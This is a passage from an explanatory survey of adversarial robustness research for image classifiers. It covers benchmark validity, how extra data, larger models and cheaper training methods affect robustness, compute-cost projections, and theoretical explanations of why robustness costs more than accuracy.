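Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated this error on handwritten digits. They tested a network proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly and to keep those labels under any change of up to 0.4 of the brightness range. They then altered 100 digits within that limit, using an automated method designed to turn one digit into another. The network kept the original label on 96% of them but agreed with human judges on only 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers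 altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is sound, but it guarantees the same label even when a change makes that label wrong. Networks trained against larger perturbations did worse on these digits, and all the robust networks did worse than an undefended one.

A limit of 0.4 is 102 steps out of 255, far looser than the eight steps allowed on CIFAR-10. These percentages therefore do not carry over, but the underlying problem does. A pixel limit treats all directions alike, although a change of a given size may add harmless static in one direction and produce a different object in another. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that no easy replacement exists. If a measure of distance placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify everything perfectly, by choosing the nearest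 example. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem itself.

### Is the small-change test still worth running?

Critics object that pixel limits match neither human perception nor how real attackers behave. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which none of the standard ways of adding up pixel changes matched people's judgements. Its survey of 32 papers found that 27 used such measures, half of them because earlier papers had.

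In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish five kinds of attacker by what each must preserve. The first must make a change that is undetectable next to the original. The next three need only preserve the content, produce an input that looks unsuspicious, or carry some payload, such as working malware. The fifth can use any input. The paper found little security reason to study the first kind. For example, someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally has to get past an automated filter, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want to see the fight and will tolerate a bad image.

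In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede the point about real threats but defend the test as a precise minimum, because a model that fails it will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic conditions. The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both, and Gilmer and colleagues criticize only work that claims to improve security.

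The defenders' inference is sound when the real attacker can set exact pixel values, as anyone uploading an image file can. It is weaker for someone filming a screen, since the camera would probably spoil a finely computed pattern. It also fails near the top of the scale, where a perfect score would require a network to keep labelling an image "horse" when it now shows a dog. The record network failed on 1,902 images that the judges could read, so it is still far from that point.

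However, a higher robustness score may not mean that a classifier categorizes images more like people do. Carlini and colleagues list progress towards human-level ability as one reason to measure robustness, and Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two go together in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs drawn from four robust ImageNet classifiers gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people about half the time. The average had to be one half, because people had to side with one classifier or the other, but one of the four could have done much better than the rest, and none did. The results from 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. They agreed with individual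 people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time, and the classifiers with higher robust accuracy were no closer to people.

### Better rules for the attacker

Bartoldson and colleagues propose having people find the invalid images and dropping them from the test. This is simple, but which images are invalid depends on the network the attack was computed on, so people would have to judge the images again for each new record.

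Another approach is to replace the pixel limit with a learned measure of visual similarity. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) compared images by the internal features of AlexNet, and their measure had a 0.94 correlation with how noticeable people found various attacks. But the measure is itself a neural network, and attackers can fool it too.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, avoid a learned measure by judging a change by its direction as well as its size. For a photograph $x$, they take 50 training images from every other class and calculate how far the change $\delta$ moves $x$ towards each one:

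$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde{x}}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\tilde{x}-x\rVert},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde{x}-x}{\lVert\tilde{x}-x\rVert}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is an image from another class, $u$ is the direction from $x$ to that image, and $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ is the distance the change $\delta$ covers in that direction. A change that goes halfway to the other image scores 1. Heavy noise can score low even if it changes some pixel values by 240/255, because it doesn't move the image towards any particular other class.

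The team ran AutoAttack on six robust ImageNet classifiers at 16/255, then pulled each attacked image back inside the new limit. Robust accuracy rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. The best classifier went from 25% to 32%, so it still failed on about two thirds of the images. These gains are probably overestimates, because nobody redesigned the attack to exploit the new limit.

Looser rules for attacks bring back the problem of validity, because the resulting image may not clearly show its intended subject. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) describes attacks that use an image generator and ignore pixel limits. Its 60 human raters correctly labelled only 70% of the wholly synthetic images that had fooled a classifier. Some large changes leave the subject clear. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people stayed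 above 93% accuracy on photographs covered with geometric masks.

### Attacks outside the training limit

Robustness to one kind of attack seems to carry over poorly to others, though the evidence is thin. Tramèr and colleagues note that a digit classifier trained against changes of 0.3 has very little resistance at 0.4. The best ImageNet classifier in the 16/255 test was trained against changes of 4/255, and its robust accuracy is about 60% at 4/255 but 25% at 16/255. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that the better of two models at one limit may be the worse at a slightly different one. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) says it is an open question how training against small changes affects robustness to large changes that leave the label intact. A corrected benchmark could therefore make current models look worse if it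 included large harmless changes as well as excluding small harmful ones.

### What the flaw can explain

On the strict count, invalid images account for 7 of the 26 points between the record and a perfect score, or 28%. Attributing every mistake by the average person to the benchmark raises the share to 36%. The remaining 17 to 19 points come from the network failing on images that people can generally read.

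Some of that remainder may arise because the attack was designed against the network and only shown to people. Gaziv and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing people and a second robust network on the same images, which were computed against the first network. People still withstood changes about twice as large. Invalid images may also harm training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a ten-step training attack could turn a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which the network must then learn to call a horse. Nobody has measured how much this lowers accuracy.

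Correcting the benchmark would not reduce the compute needed for robustness. The estimate of $10^{30}$ FLOPs is for reaching about 90%, the level at which the three judges stopped recognising the images, so it already excludes the invalid images.

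## Do more data, larger models or better algorithms lower the cost?

The estimate of $10^{30}$ FLOPs assumes the WideResNets, image generators and training methods of 2024. Different data, larger networks or better algorithms might reduce it. On CIFAR-10, data has made the most visible difference so far.

### What extra images did for CIFAR-10

In 2019 Yair Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled photographs to the training set. An ordinary classifier predicted their labels, and adversarial training then treated those predictions as correct. The resulting network scores 59.53% on RobustBench, compared with 53.08% for the network from the paper that introduced the TRADES loss the same year. Sven Gowal and colleagues showed in 2021 that generated images also improve robustness, even when the generator was trained only on the original 50,000 photographs. Two years later Wang, Pang and colleagues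 used a newer generator to raise the record again in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*.

Several of the leaderboard's runs from these years use the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, so comparing five of them makes the effect of the images easier to see.

| Year | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Extra real photographs | 65.87% |
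| 2021 | 1 million synthetic | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic, better generator | 70.69% |

Other parts of the training recipe also changed between years, so the images don't account for all of the improvement. But the two 2020 runs come from the same paper, and the one with extra photographs scored nearly nine points higher. The 2023 run used half as many images as the 2021 run and scored 4.6 points higher, which fits the finding that image quality matters as well as quantity.

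Some of the gain could be an artefact of synthetic training images that closely resemble the test photographs, a possibility that Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate in *Rethinking RobustBench*. If so, the same recipe would help less on photographs that the generator imitates less well.

### Training on a billion web images

ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, is a harder test of how much data can help. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied adversarial training to it early on, but reported robustness only to single-step attacks. The usual perturbation limit today is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit, so scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

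The big jump came from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), whose method is called AdvXL. Its largest network has a billion parameters and trained on 5.1 billion samples from DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. Because these images have captions instead of class labels, the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption, as encoded by an existing text model that was kept fixed. It scored 71.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the previous best, and took about 12 times as much compute. The paper's count of $6.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations seems to leave out backward passes, so the true figure is probably a few times higher and of the same order as the CIFAR-10 record's.

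The team also trained smaller networks, all of them vision transformers, and measured them with a 20-step PGD attack.

| Network | Images added to ImageNet | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | None | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | None | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | 13 million | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | 13 million, longer training | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
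| Huge | 13 million, longer training | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Large | 400 million | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Making the network larger without adding more images soon helped very little. On ImageNet alone, going from the large network to the huge one more than tripled the compute and gained 0.2 points. Adding 13 million images, with the same large network and the same compute, gained 1.4 points.

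From the first row to the last, robust accuracy rose by 15.7 points for 77 times the compute, or about eight points for each tenfold increase. The CIFAR-10 law predicts about three points per tenfold increase near the current record. This is the best evidence that robustness can scale well, but about half of the gain reflects better clean accuracy. The attack flipped 28% of the base network's correct answers and 18% of the last network's. If that share had stayed at 28%, the rise in clean accuracy alone would have brought robust accuracy to about 60%. Each row is a single run. The team saw no sign of saturation, but they did not fit a law that would show where the improvement ends.

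Scale also helped against attacks the network had not trained on. AdvXL trained only against changes whose size was limited at each pixel separately. Against changes limited by their overall Euclidean size, its largest network scored 70.4%, up from a previous best of 56.2%. Against changes limited by the sum of their sizes across all pixels, it scored 46.7%, up from 33.8%. Robustness therefore carries over to other attacks better than earlier, smaller studies suggested, at least when the changes are small.

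Progress since then has been slower. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% under AutoAttack, half a point more than AdvXL. During training, the loss began to oscillate and the network then overfitted to the training attacks, a problem the researchers had to work around. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) aimed for breadth in *Double Visual Defense*. They trained a version of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, on attacked web images from the start. Without ImageNet-specific training, it chose the right class name for 60.0% of attacked photographs at 4/255. Zeyu Wang and Cihang Xie worked on both web-scale studies, AdvXL and *Double Visual Defense*, so most of this evidence comes from one group.

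Web data won't supply the $10^{30}$ run, however. That run calls for 45 trillion images, around 35,000 times as many as DataComp-1B contains.

### Does a larger model help by itself?

The earliest ImageNet results suggested that larger networks could improve robustness. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that robustness kept improving as they deepened their network to 638 layers, well past the point where ordinary accuracy levels off. Their attacks had to make the network predict one randomly chosen wrong class out of a thousand, which is harder than causing any error. The AdvXL runs suggest that a larger network helps mainly when the data grows with it, as the CIFAR-10 law also predicts.

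In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Marco Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 existing vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often altering a photograph changed a model's correct answer to a wrong one. This attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

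Those two figures come from separate fits, and larger models tend to have larger training sets (the correlation is 0.59). When the team fitted both factors together, the effect of data nearly vanished:

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

The models in the joint fit also differ in design and in how carefully their makers chose the images, so the fit doesn't show that data is useless. DINOv2-G, the most robust of the 36 models with an attack success rate of 10.3%, was trained on 142 million curated images. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data were nearly as robust.

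These results don't contradict the CIFAR-10 laws, because the six kinds of test are much weaker than PGD. They use random colour changes, two sorts of geometric mask, added objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions, none of them optimised against the model being tested. One of the 36 models is OpenAI's large CLIP. *Double Visual Defense* reports that a higher-resolution version of it labels 76.6% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but none under optimised attacks at 4/255. Scale makes ordinary models considerably more tolerant of masks and odd colours but gives them no resistance to gradient-based attacks.

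Making a model larger also costs more over time than adding training data, because developers pay for the extra data once but for the extra parameters every time someone uses the model.

### Cheaper ways to train

The obvious way to save compute is to take fewer attack steps. Using only one step cuts the compute per update by two thirds, but the network may learn to resist only single-step attacks. Starting the attack from a random point reduces this risk, though training can still collapse partway through. RobustBench lists two single-step CIFAR-10 networks from 2020 at 43.21% and 43.93% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for the classic PGD network, which uses a larger architecture.

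Another method, free adversarial training, reuses gradients. The backward pass that updates the weights already computes nearly everything needed for the pixel gradients, so the program uses the same pass to update the attack. It trains on each batch several times in a row to let the attack build up, and makes fewer passes through the dataset to compensate. The attack then adds almost no computation, but it is always slightly out of date because the weights change while it develops. The free network scores 41.47%, about 2.6 points below the PGD network of the same design. A related method, You Only Propagate Once, computes most attack steps through the first layer only, and it scores 44.83% with no apparent loss. All these comparisons predate the large synthetic datasets, so they don't show whether an attack that uses so little computation would be good enough for a network that scores 74%.

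AdvXL saves compute by training in two stages. In the long first stage, the network trains on small images, 112 pixels square, under weak attacks. A short second stage uses full-size images and stronger attacks. The team estimates that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout the largest run would have taken about 20 times as much compute. They tested each shortcut on their base network.

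| Shortcut | Compute saved | Robust accuracy with the shortcut | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of 112 pixels instead of 224 in the first stage | Three quarters | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| One attack step instead of three in the first stage | Half | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| One attack step instead of three in the second stage | Half | 50.6% | 52.5% |
| No second stage at all | All of that stage | 39.3% | 52.5% |

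Weak attacks early in training therefore do little harm, as long as stronger ones follow. The second stage can use a tenth as many passes through the data as the first, but skipping it loses 13 points.

The cheapest option is to adversarially train a finished model for a short time. This appeals to developers of large models because, according to *Double Visual Defense*, adversarial training from scratch often adds five to ten times the compute to an already expensive run. The best CLIP model that others had fine-tuned in this way on ImageNet reached 42.5% accuracy against attacks of strength 4/255, compared with 60.0% for the one trained on attacked images from the start. It also lost much of its general ability. On ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from unusual angles, a fine-tuned model scored 39.6% on clean images, while the unmodified CLIP scored 71.7% and the fully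 trained one 63.3%. The comparison somewhat favors full training, since that network was also larger and had different data. But when Wang and colleagues built a chatbot that accepts images around an ordinary CLIP and added adversarial training only at the last stage, the resulting model failed completely.

Some changes to training or model design improve robustness at no extra cost. Xie and Yuille raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 20.9% to 39.2% by removing the clean images from training. They traced the harm from clean images to batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal signals using averages over a batch of images. Clean and attacked images have different averages, so mixing them gave the network the wrong scale for both. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) also found that small changes, mainly to the layers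 that first process the image, improved robustness significantly.

### What if training became six times cheaper every year?

The price of 1.8 trillion dollars for human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 holds methods fixed, and for AI in general that would be a bad assumption. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, studied how fast methods improve by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale:

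$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ keeps scores between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This common scale lets us compare models released years apart and work out how much less compute a later one needs to match an earlier one. Ho and colleagues estimate this efficiency gain at about sixfold a year.

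If robust training improved at the same rate, a 10,000-fold reduction in compute would take $\ln 10{,}000 / \ln 6$, or about 5.1 years. The $10^{30}$ run would then need only $10^{26}$ FLOPs and cost about 180 million dollars, which large AI companies could pay. That would happen in mid-2029 if we count from the methods of April 2024, or in early 2032 if we count from now.

Even then, cheaper training would not raise the maximum accuracy. The 180 million dollars buys human-level accuracy only with ideal images. With the best images available in 2024, the law limits accuracy to 84%, however much is spent. After the full 10,000-fold improvement, a training run that cost as much as the record run would reach about 80%, up from 74%.

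### How fast has robust training improved?

Only one direct measurement bears on how quickly efficiency improves. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the 2023 record about a year later with 20% fewer FLOPs, a 1.25-fold gain in efficiency. That may understate the gain, because their smaller network scored 0.9 points higher with the same compute as the old record, and by their scaling law such an increase would otherwise take about twice the compute. A 10,000-fold reduction in compute would take 41 years at 1.25-fold a year, or 13 years at twofold. Either way, the gain came from dividing compute better between the network and the data, which is a one-time improvement.

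Earlier progress was much faster. The 4.6 points that the WideResNet-70-16 design gained between 2021 and 2023 would have taken roughly 15 times the compute under the same law. If the two runs used similar amounts of compute, which the leaderboard doesn't record, efficiency improved severalfold each year, about the rate Ho and colleagues found for AI in general. Better image generators probably explain most of the improvement in robustness. A sixfold annual rate is therefore not absurd for robustness, but progress would have to speed up again.

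The sixfold yearly gain in the efficiency of robust training has not continued on CIFAR-10. If it had continued after April 2024, training would now be more than a hundred times as efficient, and a run with the same compute as the record run would reach about 78% robust accuracy. The best scores are still 74% to 75%. About two of the three points gained between the 2023 and 2024 records came with seven times more compute. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of small images with a hundred classes, the 2023 entry still ranks first on RobustBench, at 42.67%.

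A stalled leaderboard is weak evidence about what is possible, since it may mean that fewer people are trying. General AI methods improve quickly partly because companies spend heavily on them, while robustness to small pixel changes attracts far less money. AdvXL's 20-fold saving shows that large savings were possible on ImageNet once someone looked for them. But much of that saving came from shrinking the images, and CIFAR-10 images are already only 32 pixels across. Cutting attack steps could reduce compute by at most about ninefold from current practice, even if the attack itself required none.

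Shortcuts like these are therefore unlikely to produce a 10,000-fold saving. A method that makes the loss fall faster with compute is more promising. If a new method started from the same point at $10^{21}$ FLOPs but doubled the CIFAR-10 exponent of 0.117, the human-level run would need about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs and cost 57 million dollars, a larger saving than five years of sixfold gains. Nobody has demonstrated such a change. WideResNets and vision transformers seem to improve at about the same rate on CIFAR-10. The AdvXL runs improved faster, but they used a smaller perturbation and a different dataset.

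## Why does robustness cost so much more than accuracy?

A better algorithm might remove most of the extra compute that robustness needs, and make robust loss fall faster with compute, if the need comes from the way people currently train networks, but no algorithm can avoid it if it follows from the statistics of images. Theorists have blamed a shortage of examples, a shortage of parameters and the difficulty of the computation. Other researchers have examined trained networks, and blame the patterns the networks rely on or the enormous range of images they assign to a single class.

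### What one example can teach

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, make the case for data with a task simple enough to solve exactly. An input is a list of $d$ numbers, its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the numbers follow

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

The vector $\theta$ is unknown, and its entries are about 1 in size. The noise $g$ is Gaussian, and its strength $\sigma$ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, so in high dimensions the noise in any single coordinate can be much larger than the signal.

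One labelled example is still enough to classify new inputs with at most 1% error. The learner multiplies the example by its label, uses the result as weights $w$, and labels a new input $x$ by the sign of $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Over all $d$ numbers, the signal adds up to about $d$, while the noise partly cancels and adds up to about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$. The signal is therefore larger than the noise as long as $\sigma^2$ is at most a small constant times $\sqrt{d}$.

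An attacker can defeat this classifier by changing every number in the input by $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction pushes the weighted sum toward the wrong label. These changes add up, and because the weights are mostly noise of size $\sigma$, they shift the sum by about $\varepsilon\sigma d$, so the attack succeeds once $\varepsilon$ exceeds roughly $1/\sigma$. Averaging $n$ labelled examples divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt{n}$. Resisting a fixed $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ examples, which grows as $\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.

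Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no other learning method can do much better. Suppose $\theta$ is random. After $n$ noisy examples, the learner has only a rough estimate $\bar{z}$ of it. Given these examples, new inputs labelled $+1$ follow a Gaussian distribution centred on $\bar{z}$, and inputs labelled $-1$ follow an identical one centred on $-\bar{z}$. If no entry of $\bar{z}$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract $\bar{z}$ from every $+1$ input and add it to every $-1$ input. The two distributions then coincide, and any classifier gets half of the attacked inputs wrong, however much compute went into it. This attack works until $n$ reaches about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, which is nearly the number of examples that averaging needs.

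Real networks show a similar gap. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified nearly all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. It classified about 87% of clean test images correctly. They also trained networks on growing portions of SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Clean accuracy levelled off after far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

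But the size of the gap depends on the data. In a second task, every number is either $+1$ or $-1$, and noise flips some of them. Classifiers that only take weighted sums still need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds every number to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any change smaller than 1, so it can again learn from a single example. Schmidt and colleagues added a similar step to networks for MNIST, a set of almost entirely black-and-white handwritten digits, and the networks needed far fewer images to become robust. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The $\sqrt{d}$ penalty is therefore a property of one distribution, and nobody has shown that photographs closely resemble it.

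Even in the Gaussian task, hardly any of the extra examples need labels. A classifier built from one labelled example can label the rest with 99% accuracy, and averaging them still gives good weights because so few labels are wrong. Carmon and colleagues labelled their extra CIFAR-10 photographs in much the same way. This saves the cost of labelling, but someone still has to collect the images and pay for the training.

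The amount of data that robustness can require is also limited. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proves that if a robust classifier exists, the number of examples needed to identify it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the Gaussian task, this argument gives at most about $d$ examples. The method tests every candidate, which could take exponential time, so the result limits the data needed but not the compute.

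Synthetic images improved robustness even when the generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs, which suggests that a shortage of data was not the whole problem. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound covers every learning method, including those that generate extra images from the training set. If too little information in the photographs had been the only obstacle, the generator could not have helped, so earlier networks had not extracted everything the photographs contain.

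### Does a smooth fit need more parameters?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, count parameters instead of examples. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. If a network's score has Lipschitz constant $L$, an attacker who wants to change the score by 1 must move the input a distance of at least $1/L$. A lower constant therefore means more robustness. For a network $f$ with $p$ parameters that closely fits $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each, they prove that

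$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The sign $\gtrsim$ leaves out logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise and the closeness of the fit.

The theorem makes three assumptions. First, small changes to the parameters change the function only slightly, and no parameter is extremely large. Second, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional Gaussians and spheres that makes any smooth function nearly constant over most of the data. Third, the labels contain some randomness, and the network fits them more closely than the true pattern would, so it has memorised some noise.

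The formula follows from these assumptions by a counting argument. If the $n$ examples are randomly labeled $+1$ or $-1$, the chance that a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits all the labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, because isoperimetry makes it hard for a smooth function to be near $+1$ on many inputs and near $-1$ on many others. A family of networks with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most $e^{\,p - nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$, and rearranging that condition gives the formula.

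For CIFAR-10, $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 3,072, so $nd$ is about $1.5\times10^8$. Fitting the training set without requiring smoothness would take only about 50,000 parameters. The record network has 366 million parameters, more than twice $nd$, and still gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong. By this law, at least, a shortage of parameters can't be the main reason for those errors.

The law applies only to examples that a network fits more closely than their noise allows. The record network trained on far more than 50,000 images, and with 500 million images $nd$ would be about $1.5\times10^{12}$. But a network trained on most images only once or a few times has little opportunity to memorise them, so most of them probably shouldn't count towards $n$.

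Bubeck and Sellke doubt that $d$ should be the raw number of pixel values, because images vary in far fewer ways, and they suggest using a smaller effective dimension instead. If that dimension is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that robust networks for MNIST need one to ten million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around three million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, but the law's estimate comes closer to these results than the older rule of thumb of one parameter per example.

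For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predict that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, which would make today's robust networks far too small. Their calculation uses 14 million photographs and an effective dimension of roughly a thousand or more. However, the usual benchmark has only 1.28 million training photographs, and an estimate they cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. With those two figures, the requirement falls to about 50 million parameters. The prediction is too uncertain for a company to use in deciding how large a network to build.

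Photographs may also violate isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops this assumption and proves a weaker bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any data within a bounded region. By that bound, fitting CIFAR-10 robustly might take as few as 50,000 parameters, although so few may not be enough. Wu and colleagues note that a network with a million parameters can already fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly.

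They also prove that a function of any size that fits noisy data this closely has a Lipschitz constant of order at least $n^{1/d}$. Because this bound grows with the amount of data, they suggest that a smaller training set may sometimes improve robustness. The effect would be negligible for CIFAR-10, where $d$ is 3,072 and $n^{1/d}$ rises only from 1.004 for 50,000 images to 1.01 for 45 trillion.

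These bounds all concern how smoothly a network fits its training set, but robust accuracy is measured on new images. More, Das and colleagues (2026) try to connect the two in *Does Order Matter*. If a network has a squared training loss of $r$ and a Lipschitz constant of $L$, an attack of size $\rho$ can raise that loss to at most $(\sqrt{r}+L\rho)^2$. On new data, the loss can't fall below the noise in the labels. Suppose the noise is 0.10, the network fits its training set perfectly, and $L\rho$ is 0.1. The loss under attack is then at most 0.01 on the training data but at least 0.10 on new data.

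But this guaranteed gap is largest when $\rho$ is zero, meaning there is no attack, so it measures the harm from memorising noise rather than any added difficulty of robustness. The paper's main bounds have no term for the number of parameters, and it reports no experiments, so it doesn't yet estimate the resources needed for robust accuracy.

### A claim that bigger models are provably safer

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, extend the argument for size to in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They analyse a simplified model with one layer of linear attention, which has to solve regression problems. The attacker may shift the distribution of problems by a distance $\rho$. Apart from a small remainder, their bound on the expected error is

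$$\text{error under attack}\ \le\ \text{error without attack} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $m$ is the width of each attention head, $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. For a given amount of extra error, the shift the model can tolerate grows as $\sqrt{m}$, so doubling that shift requires heads four times as wide.

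This result is weaker than the title suggests. An upper limit on the error of large models doesn't show that small models do worse. Also, the dependence on $m$ comes from an assumption about how a model's sensitivity shrinks as its heads get wider. The lemma cited to support this assumption bounds sensitivity using the prompt examples and regularisation strength, but $m$ doesn't appear in it. Zhang and colleagues checked their key derivations with the proof assistant Lean, but this check can't establish whether the assumption holds for real models.

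They also tested 21 real language models with up to 7 billion parameters by flipping the labels of some examples in the prompt. With eight examples, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models stayed above 70% accuracy until about 44% of the labels were wrong, and the 3-billion-parameter models until about 59% were. With four examples, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 3-billion one. Across all 21 models, tolerance for wrong labels correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on unaltered prompts, so the trend may largely reflect general competence. A model that still answers correctly when most of its examples are wrong is probably relying on what it already knew rather than learning robustly from the prompt.

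### Tasks where a robust classifier is hard to find

Even with enough data and parameters, robust training could fail because finding the right parameters takes too much computation. Bubeck and colleagues construct a classification task with this problem. The two classes are well separated along a few random directions of a high-dimensional space, and the data look like Gaussian noise in all other directions. A simple linear rule also separates the classes, but small changes to the inputs defeat it. Any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data needs exponentially many of those averages to find a robust rule. Gradient descent, which trains almost all neural networks, is one such algorithm.

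*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a related task in which every input is a string of bits and the first bit gives the label. The other bits are truly random for one class and pseudorandom for the other, meaning that a formula expanded them from a short random seed. An ordinary classifier can always be right by reading the first bit. If an attacker sets that bit to 0 in every input, the classifier has to tell pseudorandom bits from random ones. Anyone with a secret key can do this, so a robust classifier exists, but a learner without the key can't find one efficiently unless it breaks the cryptography.

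Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, point out that the classifier with the key can efficiently handle only a few altered bits. They use error-correcting codes to build tasks with a robust classifier that tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits but is still hard to learn. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also construct tasks for which every robust classifier is too slow to run.

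Classifying photographs is probably unlike the constructed tasks, where an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn. Degwekar and colleagues prove that any such task would yield a one-way function and, under some natural conditions, a weak form of public-key cryptography. They would be very surprised if image classification yielded a new cryptographic scheme, and they suggest that natural tasks may have an efficient learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. Results on CIFAR-10 support this view. Under attack, an efficient learner does no better than guessing on the constructed tasks, but even early adversarially trained networks scored far above the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10.

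However, this theory can't settle the economic question, because its definition of efficiency only requires that an algorithm's running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A method that needed $10^{30}$ FLOPs for CIFAR-10 could still be efficient by that standard.

Computational difficulty can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a classifier for which damaging changes exist but attackers with limited compute rarely find them. This is another artificial task, but it shows that robust accuracy, which counts every permitted change, can understate how well a classifier withstands attackers with realistic amounts of compute.

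### Patterns that people do not use

Ordinary accuracy may be easier to achieve than robustness because networks can use evidence that is easy to forge. In a toy task proposed by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, every input contains one robust feature and many weak ones. The robust feature might match the label 95% of the time, and small changes can't alter it. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but together they are nearly always right, and an attacker can reverse them all with a small change to the input.

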